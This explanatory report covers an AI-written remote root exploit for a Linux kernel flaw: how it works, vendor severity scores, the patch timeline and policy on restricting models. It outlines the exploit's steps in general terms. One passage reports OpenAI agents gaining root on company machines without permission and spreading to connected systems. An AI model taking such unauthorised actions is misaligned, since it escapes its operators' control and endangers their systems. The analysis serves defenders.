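On 27 October 2026, Anthropic reported that one of its unreleased research models had written an exploit that runs commands as root on a Linux server over a network, without a password or any action by a user. The exploit works only if the server accepts connections over Multipath TCP, an extension that lets a single connection use several network routes at once. In Anthropic's test, the attack took 53 minutes. Linux's developers have confirmed and fixed the flaw, CVE-2026-98432, but Anthropic has kept the exploit secret. As of late November, there was no public sign that anyone else had repeated the attack.

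### Memory released too early

Most internet traffic, including web pages, email and remote logins, uses a protocol called TCP. To open a TCP connection, one machine sends a request, the other replies, and the first confirms. Under IPv4, the older version of the internet's addressing system, the request can also carry extra instructions called IP options, which Linux stores to use in its reply.

TecAdmin's *CVE-2026-98432*, which draws on an analysis by the network company Akamai, explains the flaw. When the connection is complete, Linux creates a new record for it and hands over the stored options without copying them. If the client repeats its request at that moment, one processor may still be reading the options to prepare another reply when a second processor releases them. The flaw is therefore a use-after-free triggered by a race.

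The equivalent code for IPv6 makes a copy, so it doesn't have this flaw, according to CNews' *В ядре Linux найдена крайне опасная «дыра» 10-летней давности* (2026). Mynavi News' *Linuxカーネルに重大な脆弱性、遠隔攻撃の恐れ* (2026) adds that IPv6 has a related problem under certain conditions, which the developers plan to fix separately. The IPv4 flaw has been in Linux since version 4.4, released in January 2016. Kernel developer Eric Dumazet's fix makes the kernel wait until no processor can still be reading the options before it releases them.

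### One flaw, used twice

The exploit first used the flaw to get past KASLR. IT-Administrator explains that the kernel reads a length the attacker controls, copies too many bytes into its reply and sends them back. A reply that happens to include a kernel address shows the attacker where the kernel is in memory. This step took 48 minutes, and gaining control took another five. The exploit used the same race to overflow a buffer and change the address of a function the kernel was about to call. The attacker's data then led the kernel through a series of its own functions, ending with a shell command that ran as root.

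Kumari writes that the flaw could be combined with other weaknesses, which suggests a chain of several flaws. But LWN says the same flaw can either disclose kernel memory or cause an overflow, and Punto Informatico's *Claude ha hackerato Chrome, Safari e Android in pochi secondi* says the model used it twice. These more technical accounts are probably right. If so, the flaw is unusually useful to an attacker because it provides both the leak and the memory write, which normally require separate flaws.

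### Why a lost race has to be harmless

If the exploit loses the race, only that connection attempt fails, so it can retry. The server also keeps running between the two phases, so the address leaked in the first phase is still correct in the second.

The 48 minutes is a rough guide to how long other attacks would take. If every attempt has the same small chance of leaking an address, and the average wait really is 48 minutes, the chance of success within two hours is

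1 − e^(−120/48) ≈ 92%

But if 48 minutes is the result of a single run, the true average could be very different. On the same assumption, the 95% confidence interval for the average runs from 13 minutes to about 32 hours. Even 32 hours wouldn't necessarily deter an attacker, since the program can run unattended and attack many servers at once. The larger risk for the attacker is detection. Normal traffic almost never uses IP options, as TecAdmin points out, so a long series of requests containing them should stand out to anyone who monitors for it.

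Even when the exploit wins the race, it can still do damage. According to TecAdmin, triggering the flaw will most likely corrupt memory or cause an immediate crash. ITmedia's *【RHELとOpenShiftを直撃】LinuxカーネルにCVSS 9.8の緊急脆弱性、アップデートできないときの暫定策は？* reports that an attacker needs precise control of the heap to run code reliably.

The risk of a crash could matter a great deal if the exploit has to win many races before it finds an address. Suppose, purely as an illustration, that it needs 20 wins and that each win has a 5% chance of crashing the server. The chance of getting through all 20 without a crash is

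0.95^20 ≈ 36%

IT-Administrator reports how long each phase took but not how often the test server crashed, which would be just as useful for judging the exploit's reliability.

### Protections that FreeBSD lacked

Calif acknowledged that FreeBSD's missing protections made its file server easier to attack than a modern Linux kernel. The Linux exploit is therefore a better test of what models can do against a defended system.

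| | FreeBSD file server | Linux server with Multipath TCP |
|---|---|---|
| Position of the kernel | Fixed and predictable | Random at each start, until the exploit leaked an address |
| Stack canary | None for the overflowed buffer | Protects return addresses, but the exploit changed a different kind of address |
| Triggering the flaw | Depends on the content of a request | Also depends on winning a race |
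| Feature the server must have | An optional Kerberos module | A program that accepts Multipath TCP |
| Exploit that outsiders can test | Calif's, for the same flaw | None |

CVE-2026-98432 was already in the kernel in the spring, when Mythos Preview failed to build any remote Linux exploit, so the later success wasn't due to a new weakness in Linux. Mythos Preview either missed the flaw or couldn't exploit it.

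The newer model may be better, but Anthropic also put a lot of effort into the search. Punto Informatico reports that the team spent several months testing the model on complex software, using a platform that ran many agents in parallel. Some agents read code, while others looked for routes to protected data or tried to bypass a program's restrictions. Without a comparable run by Mythos Preview, the effect of the model can't be separated from the effect of the longer search.

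IT-Administrator mentions only one defence, kernel address randomisation (KASLR), so it's unclear whether control-flow integrity or memory tagging was on. Either might have blocked this exploit. The result is good evidence that a model can get past address randomisation remotely, but it doesn't show that the exploit would work on a kernel with every available defence.

### What outsiders can't yet check

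It is unclear how much humans helped. Anthropic says it intervened little, but Punto Informatico objects that the company doesn't explain what its researchers contributed at each stage. For the FreeBSD flaw, Anthropic's critics could examine Carlini's emails and compare his account with Calif's 44 published prompts. Anthropic is not known to have released anything similar for the Linux exploit. The published examples are also the best results of a months-long search, so they don't show how often the model failed on targets of similar difficulty.

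It is also unclear whether the model wrote the exploit before the flaw was fixed. Dumazet's fix entered Linux on 5 October, and the kernel's security team published the CVE on 15 October. TecAdmin says that Anthropic reported the root exploit to vendors on 27 October, three weeks after the fix became public. If the model wrote the exploit during those weeks, it could have used the fix as a guide, and the exploit would be for an N-day rather than a zero-day. CNews says that the model also found the flaw, but dates the discovery to 27 October, which is impossible. IT-Administrator reports that Anthropic informed all affected vendors in advance, which makes it more likely that the model was working on a flaw nobody else knew about but doesn't establish when the exploit was ready.

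IT-Administrator and Kumari also don't say which Linux distribution or kernel version Anthropic attacked, how busy the server was, or whether the attacker's machine was on the same local network. Root.cz's *Postřehy z bezpečnosti* stresses that exploitation took 53 minutes even in the laboratory. An attack on a busy server across the internet might take longer.

Anthropic is withholding the exploit. The fix and Akamai's analysis show that the flaw exists, but not that anyone can reliably use it to gain root access. Root.cz points out that Anthropic's October report includes no independent replication of any of its tests. Outsiders couldn't repeat the model's part of the work anyway, because the model isn't publicly available.

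As of 23 November, the date of the most recent evidence, TecAdmin knew of no public working exploit. It quotes Amazon's cloud division as having "no evidence that this issue has been leveraged" in attacks. It also mentions a security company's report that someone was scanning the whole internet for exposed systems. The scanners could be researchers or attackers, and scanning for a vulnerable server is much easier than taking it over. Someone may have reproduced the exploit privately, but there was no confirmed report of an outside reproduction before December.

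### More than Multipath TCP

The flaw affects many more servers than the demonstrated attack does. IT-Administrator's *Kernel-Lücke* reports that, according to Red Hat, whose Linux distribution many companies use, the flaw does not require Multipath TCP. The faulty code handles ordinary IPv4 connection requests, so an attacker can reach it through any open TCP port, such as one used for web pages or remote login. Anthropic has demonstrated root access only where a program accepts Multipath TCP. Elsewhere, the known danger is a crash or corrupted memory.

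A server without Multipath TCP may still be exploitable, though nobody has publicly shown an exploit that gains root without it. *ИИ Claude взломал ядро Linux за 53 минуты* (2026) says that Anthropic chose Multipath TCP only as a convenient way to demonstrate a remote attack. According to TecAdmin, Akamai also warns that disabling it doesn't by itself prevent exploitation. Ubuntu's *Fixes available in -proposed pocket for CVE-2026-98432* argues that advice to disable it is based entirely on the description of Anthropic's exploit, and that security updates are the only appropriate remedy.

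Any server with the faulty code and an open IPv4 port needs the fix, whether or not it uses Multipath TCP. Servers that do use it are more urgent because, if Anthropic's account is correct, an exploit that gives root access to them already exists. CNews warns in its headline about VPNs (services that carry private traffic through an encrypted connection) around the world, but acknowledges that nobody has demonstrated an exploit against OpenVPN, the product it names.

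Many administrators don't know that they use Multipath TCP. The extension lets a phone keep a connection open when it moves from Wi-Fi to a mobile network. A server that accepts it also accepts ordinary TCP, so turning it on rarely causes visible problems. Since version 1.24, the Go programming language has enabled Multipath TCP by default for programs that listen for incoming connections. If the kernel supports and allows it, these programs accept Multipath TCP even if neither the developer nor the administrator chose it.

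Go is popular for software that waits for connections. TecAdmin lists proxies, which pass traffic between other machines, and parts of Kubernetes, a system for running large numbers of containers. LWN reports a warning from Go's security team on 29 October and describes the default as applying to all programs written in Go. TecAdmin, Root.cz and CNews limit it to Go 1.24 and later, which is probably correct. The setting depends on the Go version used to build the program, so updating the operating system doesn't change it in a program that is already installed.

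Whether Multipath TCP is on by default also depends on the distribution. According to IT-Administrator, Red Hat disables it by default, so a Go program there would use ordinary TCP unless an administrator had changed the setting. That protects the server from the demonstrated attack but doesn't remove the flaw.

### From 5.9 to 9.8

Vendors initially disagreed about the severity of CVE-2026-98432. CNews lists scores of 9.8 from the kernel's developers and Ubuntu, 8.1 from Oracle, 7 from Amazon and 5.9 from Red Hat. It explains that the first two considered the attack easy to carry out and the others considered it difficult.

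Attack difficulty alone can't explain the whole range of scores. On the CVSS scale, changing Attack Complexity from "Low" to "High" reduces its weight from 0.77 to 0.44. With nothing else changed, this lowers the score from 9.8 to 8.1, which is Oracle's score. To reach 5.9, Red Hat must also have assumed less damage. Mynavi News reports that Red Hat described the possible results as a crash or memory corruption. In the table below, the entries for Oracle and for Red Hat's first score are reconstructions that fit these reports and produce the published numbers.

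| Entry | Kernel team | Oracle | Red Hat, first score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reached over a network, with no account or user action | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Attack Complexity | Low (0.77) | High (0.44) | High (0.44) |
| Confidentiality | High (0.56) | High (0.56) | None (0) |
| Integrity | High (0.56) | High (0.56) | None (0) |
| Availability | High (0.56) | High (0.56) | High (0.56) |
| Exploitability | 3.89 | 2.22 | 2.22 |
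| Impact | 5.87 | 5.87 | 3.60 |
| Base score | 9.8 | 8.1 | 5.9 |

"None" under Confidentiality and Integrity means the attacker can neither read nor change data. That rating fits an attack that only crashes the server, but not one that gives the attacker root.

The assumption about damage lowered the score more than the assumption about difficulty. With low complexity and only a crash, the formula gives 7.5, which is 2.3 points below the kernel team's score. Increasing the difficulty alone lowers that score by 1.7 points. *ИИ Claude взломал ядро Linux за 53 минуты* attributes Red Hat's score to the difficulty of winning the race, but that explains less than half of the gap between the two scores.

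Amazon's score of 7 is harder to interpret. The formula produces it for a difficult network attack that can crash the server but causes only limited leaks and changes to data. It also produces 7 for a difficult local attack that gives someone with an ordinary account full control. Amazon may have had either attack in mind, although the second would contradict the other vendors' view that the attack is remote.

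Oracle's score follows the scale's written rules most closely. The examples in FIRST's definition of high complexity include repeated attempts to win a race and getting past advanced protections, and Anthropic's exploit involves both. The kernel team's choice is still defensible in practice, because losing a race only delays the attacker. The scale has only two levels of complexity, so it has no separate level for a difficult attack that can be repeated indefinitely.

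Red Hat later raised its score to 9.8. ITmedia reports that the revised assessment rates complexity as low and damage as high in all three categories, although Red Hat still says that running code reliably requires precise control of the heap. Press reports from 30 October still gave the lower score, so the change probably came after Anthropic's announcement. The existence of an exploit alone shouldn't affect a base score, but this one showed that the damage could go far beyond a crash, so the old ratings for confidentiality and integrity could no longer be justified. On 23 November, TecAdmin mentioned Red Hat's revision but none by Oracle or Amazon.

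Root.cz's *Kritická chyba v implementaci TCP ohrožuje linuxové jádro* cautions that even a score of 9.8 doesn't mean an attacker can take over every Linux server in the same way.

### Anthropic's other October results

None of the other four attacks in the October report gives root access over a network. In Chrome, the model combined four flaws so that opening a malicious web page started the Calculator app on a Mac, outside the browser's sandbox. IlSoftware.it's *Anthropic Claude trova e concatena exploit reali contro Chrome, Safari, Android, Windows* notes that Google's bulletin for Chrome 156 credits several flaws to Anthropic researchers "assisted by Claude". This independently confirms part of that work, but not the finished chain. The Safari attack lets a malicious page read data belonging to other websites. The Android attack extracts photos and other information from a locked phone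 that the attacker has in hand. In Windows, the model found a network flaw that can crash a server remotely. IT-Administrator says that Anthropic found more flaws in Linux's networking code that could allow remote code execution, but describes no working exploit for them.

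## Why does root access without credentials matter, and can fixes arrive in time?

An exploit that needs no credentials makes every machine it can reach a possible target, because the attacker doesn't have to steal a password or trick an employee. A program can attack one machine after another, and each machine it takes over can attack more. Updates prevent this only if they arrive before the attack. For CVE-2026-98432, the Linux flaw that Anthropic's remote exploit used, ordinary Ubuntu users waited more than four weeks for a fix that attackers could already read in the kernel's source code. No public exploit appeared in that time, but AI companies are now reporting flaws much faster than maintainers fix them.

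### Every reachable machine is a target

An attacker who needs a foothold must spend some effort on each victim, such as writing a convincing email or buying a stolen password. With an unauthenticated exploit, the attacker only has to find machines that run the vulnerable software, and scanning the internet for them takes little effort. IlSoftware.it's *Falla critica CVE-2026-98432 in Linux* (2026) cites an estimate by security researcher Marcus Hutchins that more than two million servers may be exposed to CVE-2026-98432. Anthropic's exploit would give root on only some of them, since the server must be running a program that accepts Multipath TCP.

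Such a flaw can also allow the spread of a worm, a program that copies itself from machine to machine without anyone's help. In May 2017, the WannaCry worm spread through a flaw in Windows file sharing that needed no password. It encrypted the files on each computer and demanded payment. The UK's National Audit Office reported that WannaCry affected more than 200,000 computers in at least 100 countries and disrupted about a third of England's health trusts.

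Microsoft had released a patch 59 days before the WannaCry attack. A month after the patch, a group called the Shadow Brokers published a working exploit, which most researchers attribute to the US National Security Agency. WannaCry's creators therefore didn't have to write the hardest part of their worm. Hutchins largely stopped the worm by registering a web address that each copy checked before it ran.

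Anthropic's Linux exploit took 53 minutes in the laboratory, which is slow for a worm. But suppose that every infected server took over one new server in that time, always found a fresh target and never crashed it. The number of infected servers would double every 53 minutes, and after 18 doublings it would be

2^18 ≈ 262,000 servers, in 18 × 53 minutes ≈ 16 hours

A real worm would be slower. Copies would waste time on servers that were already infected, and an exploit for one kernel build may fail on another, so the worm would have to carry or create many versions. In Hacktron's PHP test, the two strongest models took between 3.5 and just over 6 hours to adapt a finished exploit to one new target. Nobody has reported a worm that uses CVE-2026-98432.

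### How a local exploit completes an attack

An intruder who breaks into a web server usually gets only the web service's limited account. With a local privilege escalation, the intruder can read every password and key on the machine, switch off its security software, and use the machine to attack others on the same network.

OpenNET's *GhostLock, BadEpoll и Januscape* describes a recent example, a Linux flaw from 2011 called GhostLock (CVE-2026-43499). It lets an ordinary user gain root access and escape a container. Combined with browser flaws, it can let a malicious web page run commands as root on a visitor's computer. The exploit reportedly works 97% of the time, and Google paid $92,337 for its use against the hardened kernel in the kernelCTF programme. An AI-based tool called VEGA found the flaw.

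Shared servers are especially exposed because the attacker can be a customer. Web hosts, universities and companies that run other people's containers let strangers run programs on a kernel that many users share. A user who becomes root can read everyone else's data. In June 2026, the security company JFrog published another Linux privilege escalation, DirtyClone. According to Linuxiac's *Canonical Confirms Ubuntu Fixes for DirtyClone Linux Kernel Flaw*, Canonical, which makes Ubuntu, warned that the flaw could let a program escape from a container, though nobody had published an exploit that did so.

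Virtual machines separate customers better because each one has its own kernel, but the software that runs them also has flaws. Januscape (CVE-2026-53359) is a 16-year-old bug in KVM, the part of Linux that runs virtual machines. According to OpenNET, it lets someone with root inside a virtual machine gain root on the host. The published code only crashes the host, but the researcher who found the flaw says he is withholding a version that takes over the host. A customer could in principle use GhostLock to become root in a virtual machine and then use Januscape to escape to the host.

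OpenAI recommends isolation tools such as Firecracker, which runs small virtual machines, to limit the damage from kernel flaws. Anthropic's (2026) list of flaws includes a high-severity one that Claude found in Firecracker itself, which lets a virtual machine write to host memory it should not be able to access. Isolation still helps because an attacker needs another flaw to get past it, but models can search for that flaw too.

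SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Agents Exploited Linux Kernel Flaw on Company’s Own Systems* reports that on 19 July 2026, some of OpenAI's AI agents used a local exploit to gain root on one of the company's machines without permission, then reached other connected systems. They had adapted an already public exploit for CVE-2026-53362, a publicly known Linux kernel flaw. OpenAI described the incident as unrelated to its agents' attack on the AI company Hugging Face earlier that month.

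The US cybersecurity agency CISA added the flaw to its list of known exploited vulnerabilities on 27 August and recommended patching it by 30 August. SecurityWeek knew of no other attack that had used the flaw, so the listing seems to be based on what OpenAI's agents did. The agents did much less than write an exploit for an unknown flaw, but it was enough to get root access. The patch would have blocked this particular exploit.

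### What changes when a model writes the exploit

WannaCry's authors depended on a leak because few people could write the exploit they needed. A model can supply exploits without a leak, and the effect on attackers depends on how many machines each exploit can reach:

exploit cost per target = cost of writing the exploit ÷ number of targets

Cheap exploits matter most for uncommon software, which used to be protected partly because few attackers thought it worth the trouble. For software that only 100 companies use, $100,000 of expert work (an illustrative figure) comes to $1,000 per company, while $2,000 in model fees comes to $20. Anthropic paid roughly $2,000 for each working Firefox exploit in its test with Opus 4.6. For a flaw on two million servers, a lower price hardly changes the attacker's decision, because even a $1 million exploit costs only 50 cents per server.

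Speed matters most once a fix is public. Opus 4.6, with a person guiding it, took less than a day to turn FreeBSD's advisory into a root shell, and administrators often take longer than that to schedule a restart. Attackers also benefit from being able to make many attempts. OpenAI's agents studied more than 5,000 parts of the Linux kernel in 12 hours, so an attacker with a similar system could be wrong about nearly all of them and still find a usable flaw.

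Writing exploits also takes less skill now. Anthropic engineers with no security training got exploits by asking Mythos Preview for them overnight. But skilled attackers benefit too. In 2025, Anthropic reported a campaign in which suspected Chinese state-sponsored attackers used Claude Code against about 30 organisations, according to SC Media. A group like that already knows how to hide inside a network and what to steal, so exploits may be one of the few things it lacks.

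OpenAI treats this combination of abilities as a separate level of danger. The April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for handling risky capabilities, sets two thresholds for cybersecurity. A model reaches the lower one, High, if it removes existing obstacles to large-scale attacks, for instance by automatically finding and exploiting flaws that are useful in real operations. It reaches Critical if it can use tools to find and write working zero-day exploits of every severity in many well-defended, important systems without human help. It also reaches Critical if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on well-defended targets when given only a general goal. High requires safeguards before release, and Critical also requires them during development.

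On 1 September 2026, OpenAI named GPT-6 Astra as the first model at the Critical level, according to its post *Path to Astra*. The company began releasing the model two days later but limited its full cyber capabilities to a small group of testers.

The threshold depends on words that leave a lot to OpenAI's judgement, such as "many" and "hardened". OpenAI's October scan of Linux with a later, specialised model shows how hard these words are to apply. That model exploited 948 flaws, but all from a local account and nearly all on one standard desktop system, so the scan showed success against few kinds of target. Outsiders can therefore learn from Astra's classification how seriously OpenAI takes the risk, but not which systems Astra can break into.

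### The race to fix CVE-2026-98432

Linux users usually get the kernel from a distribution rather than directly from its developers. The distribution has to add each fix to its own versions, test them and send them out. This can take a long time even for a flaw rated 9.8, as it did for CVE-2026-98432.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Days since the fix |
|---|---|---|
| 5 October | The fix enters the Linux source code | 0 |
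| 15 October | The kernel's security team publishes the CVE | 10 |
| 27 October | Anthropic announces its root exploit | 22 |
| By 28 October | openSUSE Tumbleweed has a fixed kernel | 23 or fewer |
| By 30 October | Debian, SUSE, Oracle and Amazon have fixed packages | 25 or fewer |
| 1 November | Red Hat releases fixes for versions 8, 9 and 10 | 27 |
| 2 November | AlmaLinux releases fixes; Canonical announces test versions for Ubuntu 22.04 to 26.04 | 28 |
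| Between 4 and 20 November | Ubuntu's ordinary updates include the fix | 30 to 46 |

The openSUSE entry comes from *Tumbleweed Monthly Update* (DeMaio, 2026). Tumbleweed takes new kernels as their developers release them, and it had moved through two further versions by the end of October, so the fixed kernel probably arrived well before the 28th. CNews lists the four distributions that had packages by 30 October. The Red Hat dates come from IT-Administrator and ITmedia, and the dates for AlmaLinux and Canonical's test versions come from IlSoftware.it.

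Red Hat released its fix five days after Anthropic's announcement. Red Hat had first scored the flaw at 5.9, judging that it could only crash a server, so it may have treated the fix as less urgent until the exploit showed that the flaw was more serious. If so, the vendors' disagreement over severity made Red Hat's customers wait longer for the fix.

Ubuntu took longer, mainly because of testing. According to Ubuntu, Canonical tests each kernel on more than 2,000 certified servers and devices before releasing it to everyone. The caution is understandable, since a faulty kernel can stop a machine from starting and the update goes to a huge number of machines at once. Help Net Security's *Ubuntu kernel CVE fixes are moving to a weekly release schedule* (2026) reports that Canonical had announced a faster system in September. Each update now takes two weeks, one for building and basic checks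 and one for thorough testing, and work on a new update starts every week.

A fix can take about three weeks under this schedule, because one that just misses the start of an update has to wait up to a week for the next. Three weeks from the CVE's publication was 5 November, and on 4 November Ubuntu's status page still listed the work as unfinished. Canonical might therefore have kept roughly to its new schedule and still have delivered the fix a month after it became public in the kernel's source code.

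Administrators who couldn't wait could install Canonical's test version, at the risk of running a kernel with undiscovered faults. They could also use a firewall to drop incoming packets that carry IP options, since the attack depends on them. Red Hat, AlmaLinux and Amazon suggested this, but IT-Administrator notes that on Red Hat's container platform, OpenShift, the rule doesn't filter traffic between containers. Canonical aims to publish a workaround within 48 hours of a flaw becoming public if a safe one exists, but its notice of 2 November included none.

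By 23 November, 49 days after the fix, nobody had published an exploit. Attackers had the corrected source code throughout, and for most of that time they also knew root access was possible. Writing this exploit was probably too hard for the models and people who tried, although anyone who succeeded would have had good reasons to keep it secret.

### After the update is ready

A new kernel protects a machine only after a restart. Ubuntu installs security updates automatically within about a day by default, as Linuxiac points out, but the old kernel keeps running until the machine restarts. Restarting a busy server interrupts its users, so administrators often wait for planned maintenance. Rebuilding containers without restarting the host doesn't apply the fix either, because containers use the host's kernel.

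Some machines wait longer for a fix, need a subscription to get it, or never receive one. When Red Hat released its main fixes, OpenShift 4 and the real-time kernels for version 9 were still vulnerable. OpenShift's machines are the kind of shared server where root access does the most damage. Ubuntu 20.04 and older get the fix only through Ubuntu Pro, which is free for up to five machines. Many routers and other devices run old Linux kernels that their makers no longer update.

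Whether fixes come out before a flaw's details are published can matter more than how fast any one distributor works. Researchers who find a flaw usually tell the maintainers privately and agree on a date for publishing the details, an arrangement called an embargo. This worked well for DirtyClone. Ubuntu released its first updates on 2 June, so administrators had 23 days to install them before JFrog published its account on 25 June.

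The embargo on Dirty Frag, a similar Linux privilege escalation flaw, broke early. LWN's *Dirty Frag* reports that Hyunwoo Kim, who discovered the flaw, had planned to publish it on 12 May. After the embargo broke, Kim released a working exploit with the agreement of the people coordinating the distributions' response. No patch existed, so every major distribution was vulnerable to an exploit that anyone could download.

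Rocky Linux responded with a source of urgent fixes for cases like this. It normally waits for Red Hat's updates because it is designed to match Red Hat's system closely. Linuxiac's *Rocky Linux Adds Security Repo for Urgent Fixes* explains that administrators have to turn the source on themselves. Its fixes also don't appear in the usual list of security updates, so people who rely on that list could miss them.

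Embargoes work only if nobody else finds the flaw and publishes it first. Of the 948 flaws in OpenAI's October run, maintainers or other researchers already knew about 360 by the time the company finished. If several groups are finding the same flaws within weeks of each other, a long embargo is risky because it delays the warning without reliably keeping the flaw secret.

### More reports than maintainers can handle

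Ten days after OpenAI's October run began, maintainers had patched 61 of the 948 flaws and had patches waiting for another 43. Another 299 were under public discussion, and the other 545 had neither a patch on the way nor a public report. The 299 may be the most dangerous in the short term, because attackers can read the discussions while users have no patch to install.

Help Net Security reports that OpenAI sent the most serious flaws first, as the Linux community had suggested. The company had sent only hundreds of reports and patches by the time it published its results. Sending all 948 at once would have given the maintainers more to read in the same amount of time, and they still had to review the proposed patches.

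Anthropic publishes more detailed figures, covering flaws that Claude models found in open-source software in the year to 2 November 2026.

| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws found by the models | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security companies | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real by those companies | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers, with or without outside review | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
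| Patched | 629 |

Maintainers had patched about 12% of the reported flaws. At that year's average pace, patching the remaining 4,458 would take around seven years. This estimate probably overstates the problem. Anthropic introduced Mythos Preview only in April 2026, so many of the reports are likely to be recent, and maintainers need time to respond. But a bigger backlog has yet to be reported. Anthropic says that human checking is the slowest step, and that it has confirmed many flaws it does not yet have the capacity to report.

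The company has started reporting some flaws to maintainers without outside review. It has reported 3,225 this way, in some cases because the maintainers asked it to. The reviewers confirmed 94% of the findings they examined, so most of the unreviewed reports are probably real too. Still, skipping review shifts the work of catching mistakes from paid reviewers to maintainers, many of whom are volunteers.

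*Слишком много уязвимостей* (2026) cites Canonical's figure of more than 1,500 new CVEs for the Linux kernel in September 2026, about 50 a day. Canonical classed just under half as high severity and about 200 as critical. AI is only part of the reason for the volume. The kernel project began assigning its own CVE numbers in 2024, and it gives one to nearly any bug that affects a running system because the bug could be a vulnerability.

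Poor reports also take up maintainers' time. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the widely used download tool curl, received so many dubious AI-written reports that he closed a reward programme that had run since 2019. Real flaws kept appearing too, and DeMaio mentions two dozen curl fixes among openSUSE's October updates. FreeBSD's small team was also short of time when Calif reported the flaws it had found.

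OpenAI acknowledges in *Patch the Planet* (2026) that maintainers already have to sort through more reports with the same time and resources. In its programme of that name, run with the security company Trail of Bits, engineers review each finding before a maintainer sees it and help with the patch. This addresses the right problem, because a tested patch saves a maintainer more work than a good description of a flaw. But somebody who knows the project still has to decide whether to accept the patch, and most projects have few such people.

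### Restricted access and its limits

AI companies have tried to give defenders a head start by limiting who can use their strongest models. Anthropic did not release Mythos Preview to the public in April 2026. Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* reports that roughly 50 organisations have access, under an initiative called Project Glasswing. They include Amazon, Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's latest AI model identifies thousands of zero-day vulnerabilities*, the plan was to fix as many flaws as possible before other companies released similar models without such restrictions.

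According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic*, a report on the programme's progress, Anthropic and its partners found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Maintainers outside the programme also benefited, since Anthropic has sent reports to 680 open-source projects. But the 10,000 figure counts discoveries, and the backlog above shows that fixes can lag far behind.

The head start was also short. By May, GPT-5.5 had exploited about three-quarters as many flaws as Mythos Preview in ExploitGym with some protections off, though OpenAI's filters kept ordinary customers from using it to exploit flaws. Open models, which nobody can restrict once they are public, still lagged well behind in Hacktron's PHP test. Restrictions therefore seem to have given defenders months of extra time, and the benefit depends on how they used it.

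Keeping a model away from attackers is difficult. Tech Times reported that someone gained access to Mythos Preview without authorisation on its first day. Each new partner adds employees and systems through which access could leak, but a programme with very few partners leaves out most defenders.

Companies also use filters to give the public a model without its most dangerous skills, but they can't cleanly separate those skills from useful ones. In Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s new AI model finds and exploits zero-days*, Anthropic's researchers say that the same general improvements made Mythos Preview better at both patching and exploiting flaws. A request to prove that a flaw is serious looks much the same whether it comes from a maintainer or an attacker. SC Media reports that Anthropic conceded to researchers that blocking suspicious requests "will create friction for legitimate research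 and some defensive work".

Published patches weaken these restrictions further, because they show attackers where the flaws were. OpenAI expects that within a few years, "even less capable models may be able to develop exploits once disclosed". If that is right, attackers with weaker models will be able to learn from the patches for flaws that a restricted model finds. Defenders still benefit overall if users install the patches quickly, but otherwise the programme may help attackers against the people who update last.

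### Do defenders gain more in the end?

Logan Graham of Anthropic told Axios (*Anthropic's new model is a pro at finding security flaws*, 2026) that he wouldn't be surprised if AI became one of the main ways of securing open-source software, or even the main one. His view is well founded, because a maintainer has to fix a flaw only once to protect everyone who updates, and developers can have a model check new code before release, when outside attackers have not yet seen it. In the long run, attackers would be searching software that a similar model had already searched.

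The chance that fixes arrive in time depends on whether the supply of flaws runs down. The 360 flaws that others had also found are encouraging, since independent searchers would rarely find the same ones if the kernel contained an almost unlimited number. Many of the worst flaws of 2026 were also ten or more years old, which suggests a backlog that maintainers could eventually clear. But OpenAI's October run, which used a stronger model and a bigger budget, found almost six times as many exploitable flaws as its July run. The kernel also changes every day. A maintainer whose search finds nothing can't know whether few flaws are left or the next model will find more.

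Attackers have the advantage until fixes are installed. They need only one flaw that works on one unpatched machine, while defenders have to find the flaw, then write, test, distribute and install a patch. Sunil Gottumukkala, head of the security company Averlon, told SecureWorld's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos Autonomously Discovers, Exploits Zero-Days* that many organisations still don't patch fast enough to keep up. He sells security services, so he has an interest in saying this, but WannaCry succeeded 59 days after Microsoft released a patch, which supports his claim. AI has made finding flaws and writing patches much faster. It has done less to speed up testing on real hardware, and almost nothing for hospitals and factories that can't restart machines during the day.

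The defenders' argument is therefore strongest for software with active maintainers and automatic updates, such as browsers and phone operating systems. It is weakest for old servers, industrial equipment and abandoned devices, where a flaw can remain exploitable for as long as the machine is in service. Discovering more flaws increases the danger to those machines unless their owners replace them or disconnect them from the network.

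Sceptics reply that most break-ins don't depend on new exploits. Attackers often log in with a stolen password, persuade an employee to run a program, or use an old flaw that the victim never patched. Verizon's *2025 Data Breach Investigations Report*, based on incidents from before these models existed, found that attackers got in through a vulnerability in about 20% of breaches and with stolen credentials in about 22%. Many of the exploited vulnerabilities were already known. An organisation that reuses passwords and runs a year-old kernel would gain more from fixing those problems than from worrying about a model's zero-days.

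That advice is sound, but the figures come from a time when new exploits were hard to develop. Attackers chose passwords and old flaws partly because they were easier to use, so they could turn to new exploits more often as those become easier to develop. Stolen passwords also make local exploits more useful, because a password often gives an intruder only an ordinary account.
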